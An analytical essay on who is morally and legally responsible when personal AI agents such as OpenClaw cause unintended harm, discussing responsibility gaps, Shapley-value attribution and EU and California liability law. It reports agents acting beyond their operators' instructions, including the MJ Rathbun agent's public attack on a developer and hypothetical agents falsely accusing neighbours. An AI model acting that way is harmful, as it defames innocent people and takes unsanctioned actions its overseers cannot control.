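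The paper concludes that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and task, not the model. But the importance of any layer, such as the model or the environment, depends on how much the alternatives differ. If five models handle a hazard in much the same way, the environment will look decisive, and adding one unusually reckless model could reverse the finding. This may explain why the conclusion seems to conflict with the AISI incidents, where nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned action used the same model.

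### Why the blame does not divide into shares

Suppose an agent running on model B with a combative identity file insulted a customer by name. Investigators recreate the situation and rerun it many times with two identity files and two models. The insult rates below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild file | 1% | 2% |
| Combative file | 3% | 20% |

Replacing the combative file with the mild one reduces the rate from 20% to 2%, so the developer of model B can attribute 90% of the problem to the file. Replacing model B with model A reduces the rate from 20% to 3%, so the operator can attribute 85% of the problem to the model. Both calculations are correct, even though the two shares add up to 175%.

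The total exceeds 100% because the two layers interact. Compared with the mild file and model A, the combative file alone adds 2 percentage points, model B alone adds 1, and the two together add 19. The other 16 points arise only from the combination, so they cannot be assigned to either layer. If the bottom right figure had been 4%, the file would have added 2 points with either model, and it would make sense to give the file a share of the increase.

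A formula can still force a division. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), the replay method described above uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to detect when events duplicate or reinforce one another. A Shapley value averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced:

file: (2 + 18) / 2 = 10 points

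model: (1 + 17) / 2 = 9 points

These values add up to 19, as they should. But the formula splits the 16 joint points equally by convention, not because of anything found in the reruns. The values would also change if investigators chose a different mild file or a different comparison model.

The reruns support the weaker claim that either change would have prevented most such insults, but they cannot establish with certainty what would have happened that day. Model B insults the customer in 2% of runs even with the mild file, so roughly one in ten of the insults seen with the combative file might have happened anyway.

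With rates like these, a few hundred reruns of each combination would be enough, but rarer acts would need far more. Investigators can save effort by starting each rerun just before the harmful step, where the act is much more likely, but this keeps everything that led up to it fixed. If a combative file made an agent search for a customer's past complaints, and the reruns start after the search, the complaints are already in the context. Swapping in the mild file at that point may change very little, which would make the combative file look less important than it was.

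## Who is morally responsible for an unintended act

Rerunning an agent can help show what caused its act, but not whether the operator or developer did anything wrong. A person can contribute to a harm without deserving blame for it, so moral responsibility requires a separate argument.

Suppose Ines runs a free tool library for her street. Her agent records loans, sends reminders and drafts notices for the street's online forum, and she has set the framework to hold every forum post until she approves it. Sam, a neighbour, writes on the forum that he returned a drill on Sunday. The forum emails his message to the agent, which replies by email that Sam keeps other people's tools and lies about it. The accusation is false, because Sam had returned the drill and it was on the wrong shelf. Ines doesn't know that the forum publishes replies to its emails, so the whole street reads the accusation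 before she does.

Neither Ines nor the designers wanted this. Some philosophers would conclude that no one is responsible, and call such a case a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This works because the specification tells the operator what to expect and so gives them control.

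A machine that changes its own rules during use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's imagined cases, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Applied to Ines's agent, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
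2. Neither Ines nor the designers had enough control over the reply to Sam, or could have foreseen it.
3. The agent itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, no one is responsible for the reply.

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while they work. The model inside an OpenClaw agent does not change during use, but the agent's notes do, and its outputs vary by chance, so the argument still applies fairly well.

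Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by ruling out the people who might be responsible. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and that they cannot predict what a weapon will do once it learns from its surroundings. The officer who orders its use seems a better candidate, since officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that this comparison may be close enough if "autonomous" only means unpredictable. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because an officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

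Sparrow's concession weakens the argument when it is applied to today's agents. An agent does not choose in Sparrow's sense just because it acts without approval for each step, so the comparison with artillery still applies to Ines's agent. However, Ines took a much smaller risk than an officer who fires shells near a village. She may be responsible in some sense without deserving blame.

### Blame, answerability and repair

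To blame someone is to hold an act against them as a fault, which is fair only if they did something wrong without a good excuse. To be answerable is to owe the people harmed an explanation of what one did and why. A duty to repair is a duty to put things right as far as possible. A person can be answerable for an act, and can have a duty to repair the harm, without being to blame. For example, a guest who trips over a loose floorboard and breaks a vase owes the host an explanation and perhaps a new vase, but it would be unfair to blame the guest.

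The argument for a responsibility gap is mainly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls a gap in blame a culpability gap and distinguishes it from three others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone others can fairly blame | Ines and the designers all have good excuses |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the act to the people it affects | Ines cannot tell Sam why the agent called him a liar |
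| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | A council runs the library and cannot explain why its agent banned Sam |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Nobody thinks it is their job to check what the agent can publish |

Each gap needs its own remedy. Better logs might help Ines explain the reply, but they would not make her guilty of anything. An active responsibility gap can exist before any harm occurs, which is when operators and designers can do the most to close it.

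Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain why it matters when no one can be blamed. People who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful. Victims are less likely to receive compensation, and their anger may fall on a scapegoat. These are good reasons to look hard for someone at fault, but they don't show that someone always is.

### The earlier decision to delegate

Ines chose to let an agent handle the library's mail, although she did not choose this reply. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to this kind of decision. In one example, a care home uses a lifting robot that was developed with physical therapists. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders for no discernible reason. No one could have predicted this combination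 of circumstances, but people had decided to let a robot lift him.

Porter separates two questions, one of which is whether a harm is attributable to someone, so that it makes sense to judge them for it. Porter attributes the harm to everyone who took part in deciding to delegate, even though they later lacked control and foresight. This includes the person who put the system to work and those who designed and approved it for that purpose.

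These people are blameworthy if they were negligent. Under Porter's stricter standard, they are also blameworthy if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. An operator who lets an agent publish notices unchecked to save a minute a week might fail to meet this standard, even if the agent has behaved well for months. Ines, who required approval for posts, probably meets it.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive elevator without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point because there may have been no safer system to sell. He also argues that society cannot do without learning machines for tasks such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. Neither defence helps much with a tool library, which could use a notebook instead of an AI agent.

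Tracing responsibility to an earlier decision still requires some foresight when the decision is made. Defenders of the approach can say that it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, such as an agent falsely accusing someone in public. After February 2026, anyone who had followed the MJ Rathbun story could foresee that. Matthias doubts that such general knowledge is enough. He says that knowing 97% of elevators work close to their best does not guarantee that a given elevator will not fail, so it does not settle who is responsible when one fails.

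People are often responsible for risks they know only in general. A driver who speeds past a school is at fault even without knowing which child might step into the road. Drivers can learn from statistics about speeding what precautions they owe, and they are at fault for failing to take them.

This also means that operators are not to blame for everything their agents do, even though almost every kind of misconduct by agents is now on record and so foreseeable. An operator who can foresee a kind of harm has a duty to take reasonable precautions against it. An operator who takes them and is unlucky has done nothing wrong, so what Sam is owed cannot depend only on whether the operator is to blame.

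### Luck and the careful operator

By Kiener's account in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Ines would owe Sam an answer even if she was not at fault. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Drivers have a duty to guard against collisions, and people who let agents write to others plausibly have a similar duty to guard against false accusations.

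Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason for doing something still applies after we fail to do it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. For the lorry driver, the next best thing includes explaining to the family what happened, describing the care he took and acknowledging his part in it. The explanation can be short if everyone already knows he was not at fault.

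Other philosophers think answerability requires more than this. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the lorry driver's judgment. One could also say that the driver is not responsible for the death at all, and that walking away would be callous because anyone closely involved in a tragedy owes the family some consideration. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as proven. Ines should go and talk to Sam on either account, so the disagreement makes little practical difference to her.

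Luck raises another problem. Suppose another library has the same files, model and forum, but its agent never accuses anyone because sampling happens to go differently. It would be odd to think worse of Ines than of the other operator, since they made the same choices. If we separate blame from answerability, we can say that neither is to blame but only Ines has a neighbour to answer to. The problem is harder when both operators were careless. Most people would be angrier with the one whose agent caused harm, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

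### Sharing responsibility and taking it on

Kiener thinks that AI leads to too many responsible people, not too few. In one of his examples, Carol's software makes a self-driving car speed up when fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, although how strongly each is obliged to answer may vary with their contribution.

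The philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that people must divide responsibility "like a pie". In his view, a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If he is right, it doesn't matter that the shares of a harm calculated from reruns can add up to more than 100%, because each person can be fully answerable to the victim.

Kiener makes an exception for people whose contribution was only a backup that was never used. This exception would rarely apply to an OpenClaw operator or the framework's makers, because the model receives the default text and the operator's text together and neither is just a backup.

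A victim can fail to get an answer even when many people are answerable. Sam could write to Ines, the forum's administrator, the framework's contributors and the model's developer, and each could refer him to the others. Kiener suggests that victims may reasonably start with whoever bears the most responsibility. With a personal agent, that will usually be the operator, who can stop the agent and knows most about how it was set up.

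A person may also be able to take responsibility deliberately. Kiener (2025) develops an account on which taking responsibility could be a normative power, which is an ability to create obligations by declaring them, as people do when they promise. Ines could announce on the forum that she will answer for everything the agent sends. Sam could then turn to her even if nobody had owed him an answer before. But Ines could not make herself blameworthy this way, because saying she was at fault would not make it true. The power is also of little use when an operator wants to stay anonymous.

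### Whether the gap is new, and whether it matters

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a special responsibility gap. People have long dealt with unexpected harm caused by employees, animals and companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that unclear blame is older than learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies can also leave nobody clearly at fault. But they think critics who dismiss the gap underestimate how much harder it is to explain and predict what an AI system does.

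A personal AI agent can do many of the things an employee can, but it cannot answer for them as an employee would. A dog cannot take the blame for biting someone either, but its range of behaviour is limited and its owner knows most of it. The usual ways of handling harm by dogs and by employees both help with agents, but neither fits completely.

John Danaher argues instead that some responsibility gaps are acceptable. Matthias himself gives an example that supports this. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

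This seems right for a space programme that a whole country pays for and benefits from. It is less fair to Sam, who did not agree to deal with an agent and gains nothing from its mistakes. Society could accept that no one is to blame for the accusation, but only if somebody still corrects it.

### Many hands and misplaced blame

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists four barriers to accountability, drawn from Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work and later research. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems accountable for it. The other three arise when people attribute harm to software bugs, blame a scapegoat, or benefit from owning a system while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

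According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and model providers, plugin authors and individual operators also contribute to it. Its licence disclaims all liability. That may affect what a victim can claim in court, but it can't remove a moral duty to someone who never agreed to the licence.

In the seminar slides *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, Giessler (2026) applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work to the MJ Rathbun case. According to Giessler, Floridi places AI agents in a new category between persons and tools, because they act autonomously but have no mind. Responsibility for their actions is spread so thinly across the user, the operator and the developer that it is no longer effective. The user intended the goal, the operator configured the system and the developer built it, but none of them intended the harm.

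This accurately describes how people excuse themselves, but it does not show that their excuses are good. It assumes that one person's responsibility shrinks when others are responsible too, which Zimmerman denies. The user and operator of a personal agent are also usually the same person, who therefore has fewer others to shift responsibility to.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. M. C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ines could become one if residents of the street blame only her and no one asks why the framework allowed an email reply to bypass her approval. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator was absent, and many readers blamed the target.

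### Twenty conditions of unaccountability

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They selected 15 papers from 472 search results on AI and unaccountability and from works found through citations. They then analysed 27 interviews they had conducted with technical, legal and other AI professionals for an earlier project. From these, they identified 20 conditions of unaccountability and wrote a diagnostic question for each, such as whether human oversight can keep up with the system.

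They applied the questions to OpenClaw using its documentation, Shambaugh's account of the attack and an independent security analysis. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not find were people deferring too readily to the system, claims that it is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure to neglect accountability.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system, which they describe as the most autonomous one publicly documented, so nobody can say whether 17 out of 20 is high compared with other systems. Three of the questions ask whether the system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or learn from consequences. A chess program would presumably fail all three. Leaving them out gives 14 out of 17, which is still a lot, but a larger share of the remaining problems look fixable.

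The answers also switch between different people. Nguyen and colleagues answer no to the question of whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene, because OpenClaw has no central off switch. That answer is right for OpenClaw's makers, but MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent at any time. Nguyen and colleagues themselves describe an operator who could have prevented the attack but was absent. The victim had no one to confront for several days, which is a serious problem, but it doesn't mean that no one was to blame.

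They also emphasise that the agent operated under an identity that could pass for human, so observers had nobody else to hold responsible. This fits the case poorly, because Shambaugh evidently did not think the agent was human. He rejected its code because he had reserved the issue for human contributors.

Nguyen and colleagues soften the claim that accountability is impossible, saying that existing measures could resolve some of the conditions and that most of the others would require new rules or incentives. Accountability is strictly impossible only where the supposed bearer lacks the necessary capacities, as an AI system does. In such cases, they suggest, people can assign liability to humans regardless of fault or restrict where the system is used. The study therefore gives good reasons not to hold the agent accountable, but much weaker reasons to think that no human can be.

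### Whether an agent could be responsible

Sparrow argues that holding something responsible makes sense only if we could punish or reward it. To be punished, a machine would have to suffer in a way that would move us, so that if we later learned it was innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. Deleting Ines's agent would not meet this standard on any ordinary view of such an agent. One expert Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim would sue the owner and not the dog.

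An agent's apology is weak evidence that it has understood anything. MJ Rathbun apologised and then kept submitting code to other projects. An agent might also write "never accuse a borrower" in its notes and follow that rule afterwards. That would be a useful correction, but Ines could add the same line herself, and it would work without anyone blaming the agent.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that we can give an agent some of the obligations of a person without deciding whether it is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it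 causes harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

This might work for an agent without an owner, but it would only compensate victims, without identifying anyone who deserves blame. It would also achieve little against Ines's agent, which has no money. If a court seized its software, she could set up a copy from the same files in an afternoon. Seizing a ship helps creditors because the ship is valuable and can't be copied. Making ordinary agents liable could also help careless operators, who could tell victims to claim against an agent that has no money. Any such scheme would need an operator or developer to provide the money in advance.

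Porter thinks future systems could bear a little responsibility themselves if they developed real concern for others, but calls this argument speculative and does not think current systems qualify. Even if one did, its operator would not automatically be excused. Similarly, a manager who gives an employee a reckless assignment can share the blame for what follows.

### Three operators and the same harm

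Paul and Greta run tool libraries on two other streets, and their agents send the same false accusation. Paul kept the stock files, turned off approvals because they annoyed him, and answered his agent's questions with "sort it out yourself". A week earlier, he had noticed the agent calling another borrower dishonest and had done nothing. Greta enjoys a row, so she told her agent to shame people who keep things and waited to see who it would pick.

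| | Ines, cautious | Paul, indifferent | Greta, wanted trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she or he intend the act? | No | No | In kind, though she chose no target |
| Blame | None, or very little | For ignoring a known risk | For seeking the harm |
| Answerable to the victim? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should help repair the harm? | Yes | Yes, at greater cost to himself | Yes, at greater cost to herself |

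Ines can say that she took reasonable precautions and could not have been expected to know how the forum handles email replies. If the forum had told her this when she signed up, her excuse would be weaker, though many people would have missed it too. Under Porter's stricter standard, someone could still ask whether the library needed an agent at all. But it helps the whole street, and her approval setting gave her reason to think the risk was small.

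The argument for a gap does not excuse Paul, even though he didn't want the accusation and could not have predicted its wording. He had seen the agent do this sort of thing before, so he had reason to expect it again, and he could have stopped it with one setting. He was already fully at fault before the agent wrote to anyone, and many equally careless operators may be just as much at fault without ever finding out.

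Greta intended to shame someone publicly and let the agent choose the victim, so her case is not strictly one of unintended behaviour. Someone who throws stones into a crowd cannot call it an accident just because they had no particular person in mind. Greta may not have wanted the accusation to be false, but she made no effort to check that it was true.

The neighbours would see the same message in all three cases, and any of the operators could give the same account as Ines. To judge them fairly, someone would need to see the settings, the operators' messages and the earlier logs. If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth about not ordering the attack, the operator most resembles Paul, but with a more combative identity file. If not, the operator resembles Greta, or someone worse who also chose the victim.

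### Duties after the act

All three operators have duties once they know what happened, and they can carry them out without settling who was to blame. The most urgent is to stop the agent from doing more harm. Ines should cut off its access to email before deleting or editing anything, because she will need its files and logs to explain what happened. She should then have the accusation removed and post a correction on the forum, because a private apology would leave the rest of the street believing that Sam steals tools.

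She should also tell Sam who she is, what the agent was supposed to do and what precautions she had taken. If she can't explain why the agent wrote the accusation, she should say so rather than pass on the agent's explanation, which may be invented. She should apologise in her own words, because an apology written by the agent would take her no effort, and Sam could reasonably see it as a further insult.

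Repair may involve more than words. If Sam lost a job because of the accusation, Ines ought to help put that right, for example by writing to the employer. How much she should pay is harder to say. She chose to run the agent and Sam did not, which is a reason for her to bear more of the cost, but a large bill would be harsh on an unpaid volunteer who had been careful. Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and they might suit this case too.

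Before restarting the agent, Ines needs to close the email route and check the agent's notes for anything hostile about Sam. If she runs it unchanged, she will be in Paul's position next time. Kiener's lorry driver is not at fault for the accident, but he can also become blameworthy afterwards by showing no concern for the family. The same applies to MJ Rathbun's operator, who left the agent running after the attack.

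### What developers and framework makers owe

On Porter's account, designers are answerable along with operators, because the designers also took part in the decision to delegate. They know less than Ines about her street but much more about how agents behave across thousands of installations, so they can expect rare acts that would surprise any single operator.

Sparrow's argument suggests that designers can pass on their responsibility by warning buyers about a system's limits. That seems fair when the buyer is an army with its own engineers. But many operators of personal agents cannot program and will never read the documentation, so putting a warning in it does little to pass responsibility to them. A warning that the agent may make false claims about people, shown when the operator first gives it an email account, would pass on more of it. The warning would still not excuse a dangerous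 default that the makers could easily have changed.

A framework's makers are particularly responsible for its defaults because many operators never change them. OpenClaw's default instruction to ask before unrequested public actions is sensible, but the model may not follow it. A framework could instead block public posts and messages to new recipients until the operator allows them. More approval requests would annoy people, and some would turn them off, as Paul did. The makers could then justify themselves to the victim much better than if nobody had offered Paul the choice.

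Designers also owe operators the means to answer for their agents. Because OpenClaw's records are incomplete, Ines may be unable to give Sam the explanation she owes him, through no fault of her own. Keeping a few weeks of the model's exact input text on her computer would use some storage and create a privacy risk, but it would let her find out whether the agent was following her instructions, a default or something in Sam's message.

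It is less clear who owes these things when hundreds of volunteers write the software. A contributor who corrected a spelling mistake in the calendar tool has no duty to Sam. The people who approve the default files and decide what a new agent may do without asking have more responsibility, even if they are unpaid. A developer that trains and sells the model has fewer excuses, because it has staff to test how the model handles accusations and can change the training if the tests go badly.

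These duties do not make designers responsible for every choice an operator makes. If the framework requires approval before the agent sends a message, and an operator keeps telling the agent not to ask, the operator is mostly at fault for the next unapproved message. The designers would share the fault if they knew that many operators do this and had done nothing to enforce the requirement.

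## Who is legally liable for an unintended act

Ines may owe Sam an explanation and an apology, but no court would order her to pay him unless he could prove a recognised legal claim. The claims open to a stranger like Sam mostly come from tort law, which compensates people for wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Many torts require fault, so a victim may get nothing from a careful operator, though others make a company pay even if it took every precaution. The rules differ between countries and between US states.

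### Why nobody can sue the agent

A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human, company or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026) that current law treats an AI system as property, which owes no duties and so cannot breach any. They quote a US appeals court's 1984 remark that "robots cannot be sued", although they can cause devastating damage.

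The European Parliament once recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. EU advisory bodies rejected the idea, partly because people could use it to avoid their own liability for harm.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot give that agreement, so the rules that make principals liable for their agents' acts do not automatically apply to AI agents. A court could still apply those rules by analogy.

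### Claims against the operator

The victim's most obvious claim is negligence, which does not require proof that anyone intended the harm. The victim has to prove that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. Ines's approval setting would count in her favour, and the warning Paul ignored would count against him.

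Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it may seem. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the argument that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when a specific failure is not. Yao accepts that this argument can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between an operator and a developer.

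Causation can be harder to prove. The victim usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a careful operator's agent insults a customer in a fraction r₀ of runs, and a careless operator's agent does so in a larger fraction r₁. The share of the careless operator's insults that care would have prevented is roughly:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Care would have prevented more than half of the insults only if carelessness more than doubles their rate. In the earlier example, where carelessness raises the rate from 2% to 20%, the share is 90%, so the victim can probably prove causation. If the rate rises only from 2% to 3%, the share is a third, and every victim could lose even though carelessness caused some of the insults.

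A court could instead hold the operator liable for the agent's conduct, the way it might hold an employer liable for an employee or an owner for an animal. The result depends heavily on which comparison the court chooses.

| Comparison | Who usually pays | Problem when applied to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer, even a careful one, for wrongs committed in the course of the job | An employee is a legal person who can commit a wrong and be sued for it |
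| Independent contractor | The contractor, and usually not the customer | The agent cannot pay, so the victim may get nothing |
| Domestic animal | The owner, even a careful one, if they knew the animal was unusually dangerous | The rule mainly covers physical harm |

Ines would have to pay Sam if a court treated her agent as an employee, but probably not if it treated the agent as a contractor. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that the employee comparison works, because an employer's liability depends on control, and an AI agent weakens that control by choosing its own methods. But many human employees also choose their own methods, and their employers are still liable for the harm they cause.

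Contract law helps only people who have, or appear to have, an agreement with the operator. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. This left open whether the agreement bound him. The organisers could have argued that he had let the agent appear to have authority to make deals. Sam, who never agreed to anything with Ines, has no such claim.

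An operator could also try to recover losses from the developer or the framework's makers under their terms of use, but those terms often exclude or limit liability, as OpenClaw's licence does.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The rule covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it applies to operators as well as companies.

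Defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. Technology and business groups had worried that an earlier version would exclude such evidence, and the California Legislature clarified in September 2025 that it is allowed.

| The operator's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to write this by itself, so I am not liable | No |
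| I supervised the agent as carefully as a sensible person would | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen an accusation of this kind | Yes |
| The agent would have written it whatever settings I had chosen | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| The developer knew that its model invents accusations | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

The first and fourth arguments overlap, because a skilled lawyer could present much of the evidence for the agent's independence as evidence about causation. The section also does not define "autonomously". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

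The ban also creates no new liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, so the legislature banned the defence before it became established.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability lets a victim claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, if a defect in the product caused the harm. It has long been uncertain whether this covers software. US courts have often refused to treat software as a product because they regard it as supplying information and ideas.

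The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question for the EU. Software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer. (The directive's term "economic operators" refers to manufacturers, importers and similar businesses, not to people who run agents.)

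The new rules replace a 1985 directive and cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A recent correction changed that date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary had finished but that progress varied widely across the 27 states. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

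Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, but the victim still has to establish a defect. A manufacturer also can't make an unsafe product acceptable by listing every conceivable side effect.

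Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer whose update makes a hosted model more aggressive therefore remains liable for a resulting defect.

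Liability is less clear when the operator edits SOUL.md or the agent rewrites its own notes. The directive doesn't mention configuration files. A victim could argue that an agent should be safe under the settings ordinary people choose, since foreseeable use includes some misuse. According to the preamble, an AI system's "continuous learning" can also amount to a substantial modification. An OpenClaw agent's notes change while its model stays the same, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as learning.

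A manufacturer has a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defence would be hard to use for false accusations or mass deletions by agents, because researchers have now documented both repeatedly. Member states may remove the defence for certain types of product.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who contribute code to such a project are not liable under it. Supplying the software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer project into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects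 in the volunteers' code.

There could be a gap in liability for agents that people install themselves. If a dangerous default in a non-commercial framework causes the harm, the framework's makers are exempt, and the model's developer can argue that its own product was not defective.

Where the directive does apply, it also helps victims in other ways. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a third party's contribution does not reduce what they owe. A liable developer would owe Paul's victim the full amount even if Paul's carelessness contributed to the harm. The victim therefore does not have to work out how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the identity file. Contract terms cannot limit the victim's claim. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that the defect caused the harm,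 the victim only has to show that this is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

However, the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. If an agent destroys a person's family photos, that person could claim the cost of restoring them. Harm to reputation, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves.

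The directive leaves national claims against careless operators unchanged. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in such claims, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. An EU resident who blames an operator, rather than a manufacturer, therefore has to rely on the ordinary law of a member state.

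### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites as an example of a company attempting the autonomy defence. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, but he actually had to apply before travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

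The case is a weak precedent for personal agents. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered a customer's question on the company's own site. It would be harder to argue that a private operator is responsible for everything an agent writes to strangers.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court penalised lawyers who had filed a brief with invented cases from ChatGPT and then defended it. The lawyers had a professional duty to check the citations and chose to file the brief, whereas the operator of an agent that publishes by itself does not decide whether to publish each text.

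*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more relevant to developers. It concerns a companion chatbot that allegedly encouraged a user to harm himself. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed by distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. The court declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution, and it did not find the product defective. Mukherjee and Chang caution that the ruling may not extend to agents without the chatbot's human-like design features.

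Another decision from May 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI*, shows how difficult a defamation claim against a developer can be. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not shown that the company was at fault.

Criminal cases have tended to focus on the person most directly involved. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

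None of these cases involved an act like MJ Rathbun's attack, and they don't settle whether a private operator must pay when a personal agent harms a stranger without being told to.

### A false attack that the operator never read

Suppose Ines and Paul both live in California, and each of their agents publishes a false claim that a named borrower steals tools. Neither operator has read the post. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent overhears its owner complaining about a colleague and attacks the colleague online. It notes that defamation law tends to presuppose some degree of intention.

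In the United States, how much fault the victim has to prove depends on who the victim is. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never saw the statement could hardly have had such doubts, so a well-known borrower would probably lose against both Ines and Paul. The borrower might argue that Paul was reckless to keep running an agent he had seen make a similar accusation, but actual malice usually concerns what the defendant thought about the particular statement.

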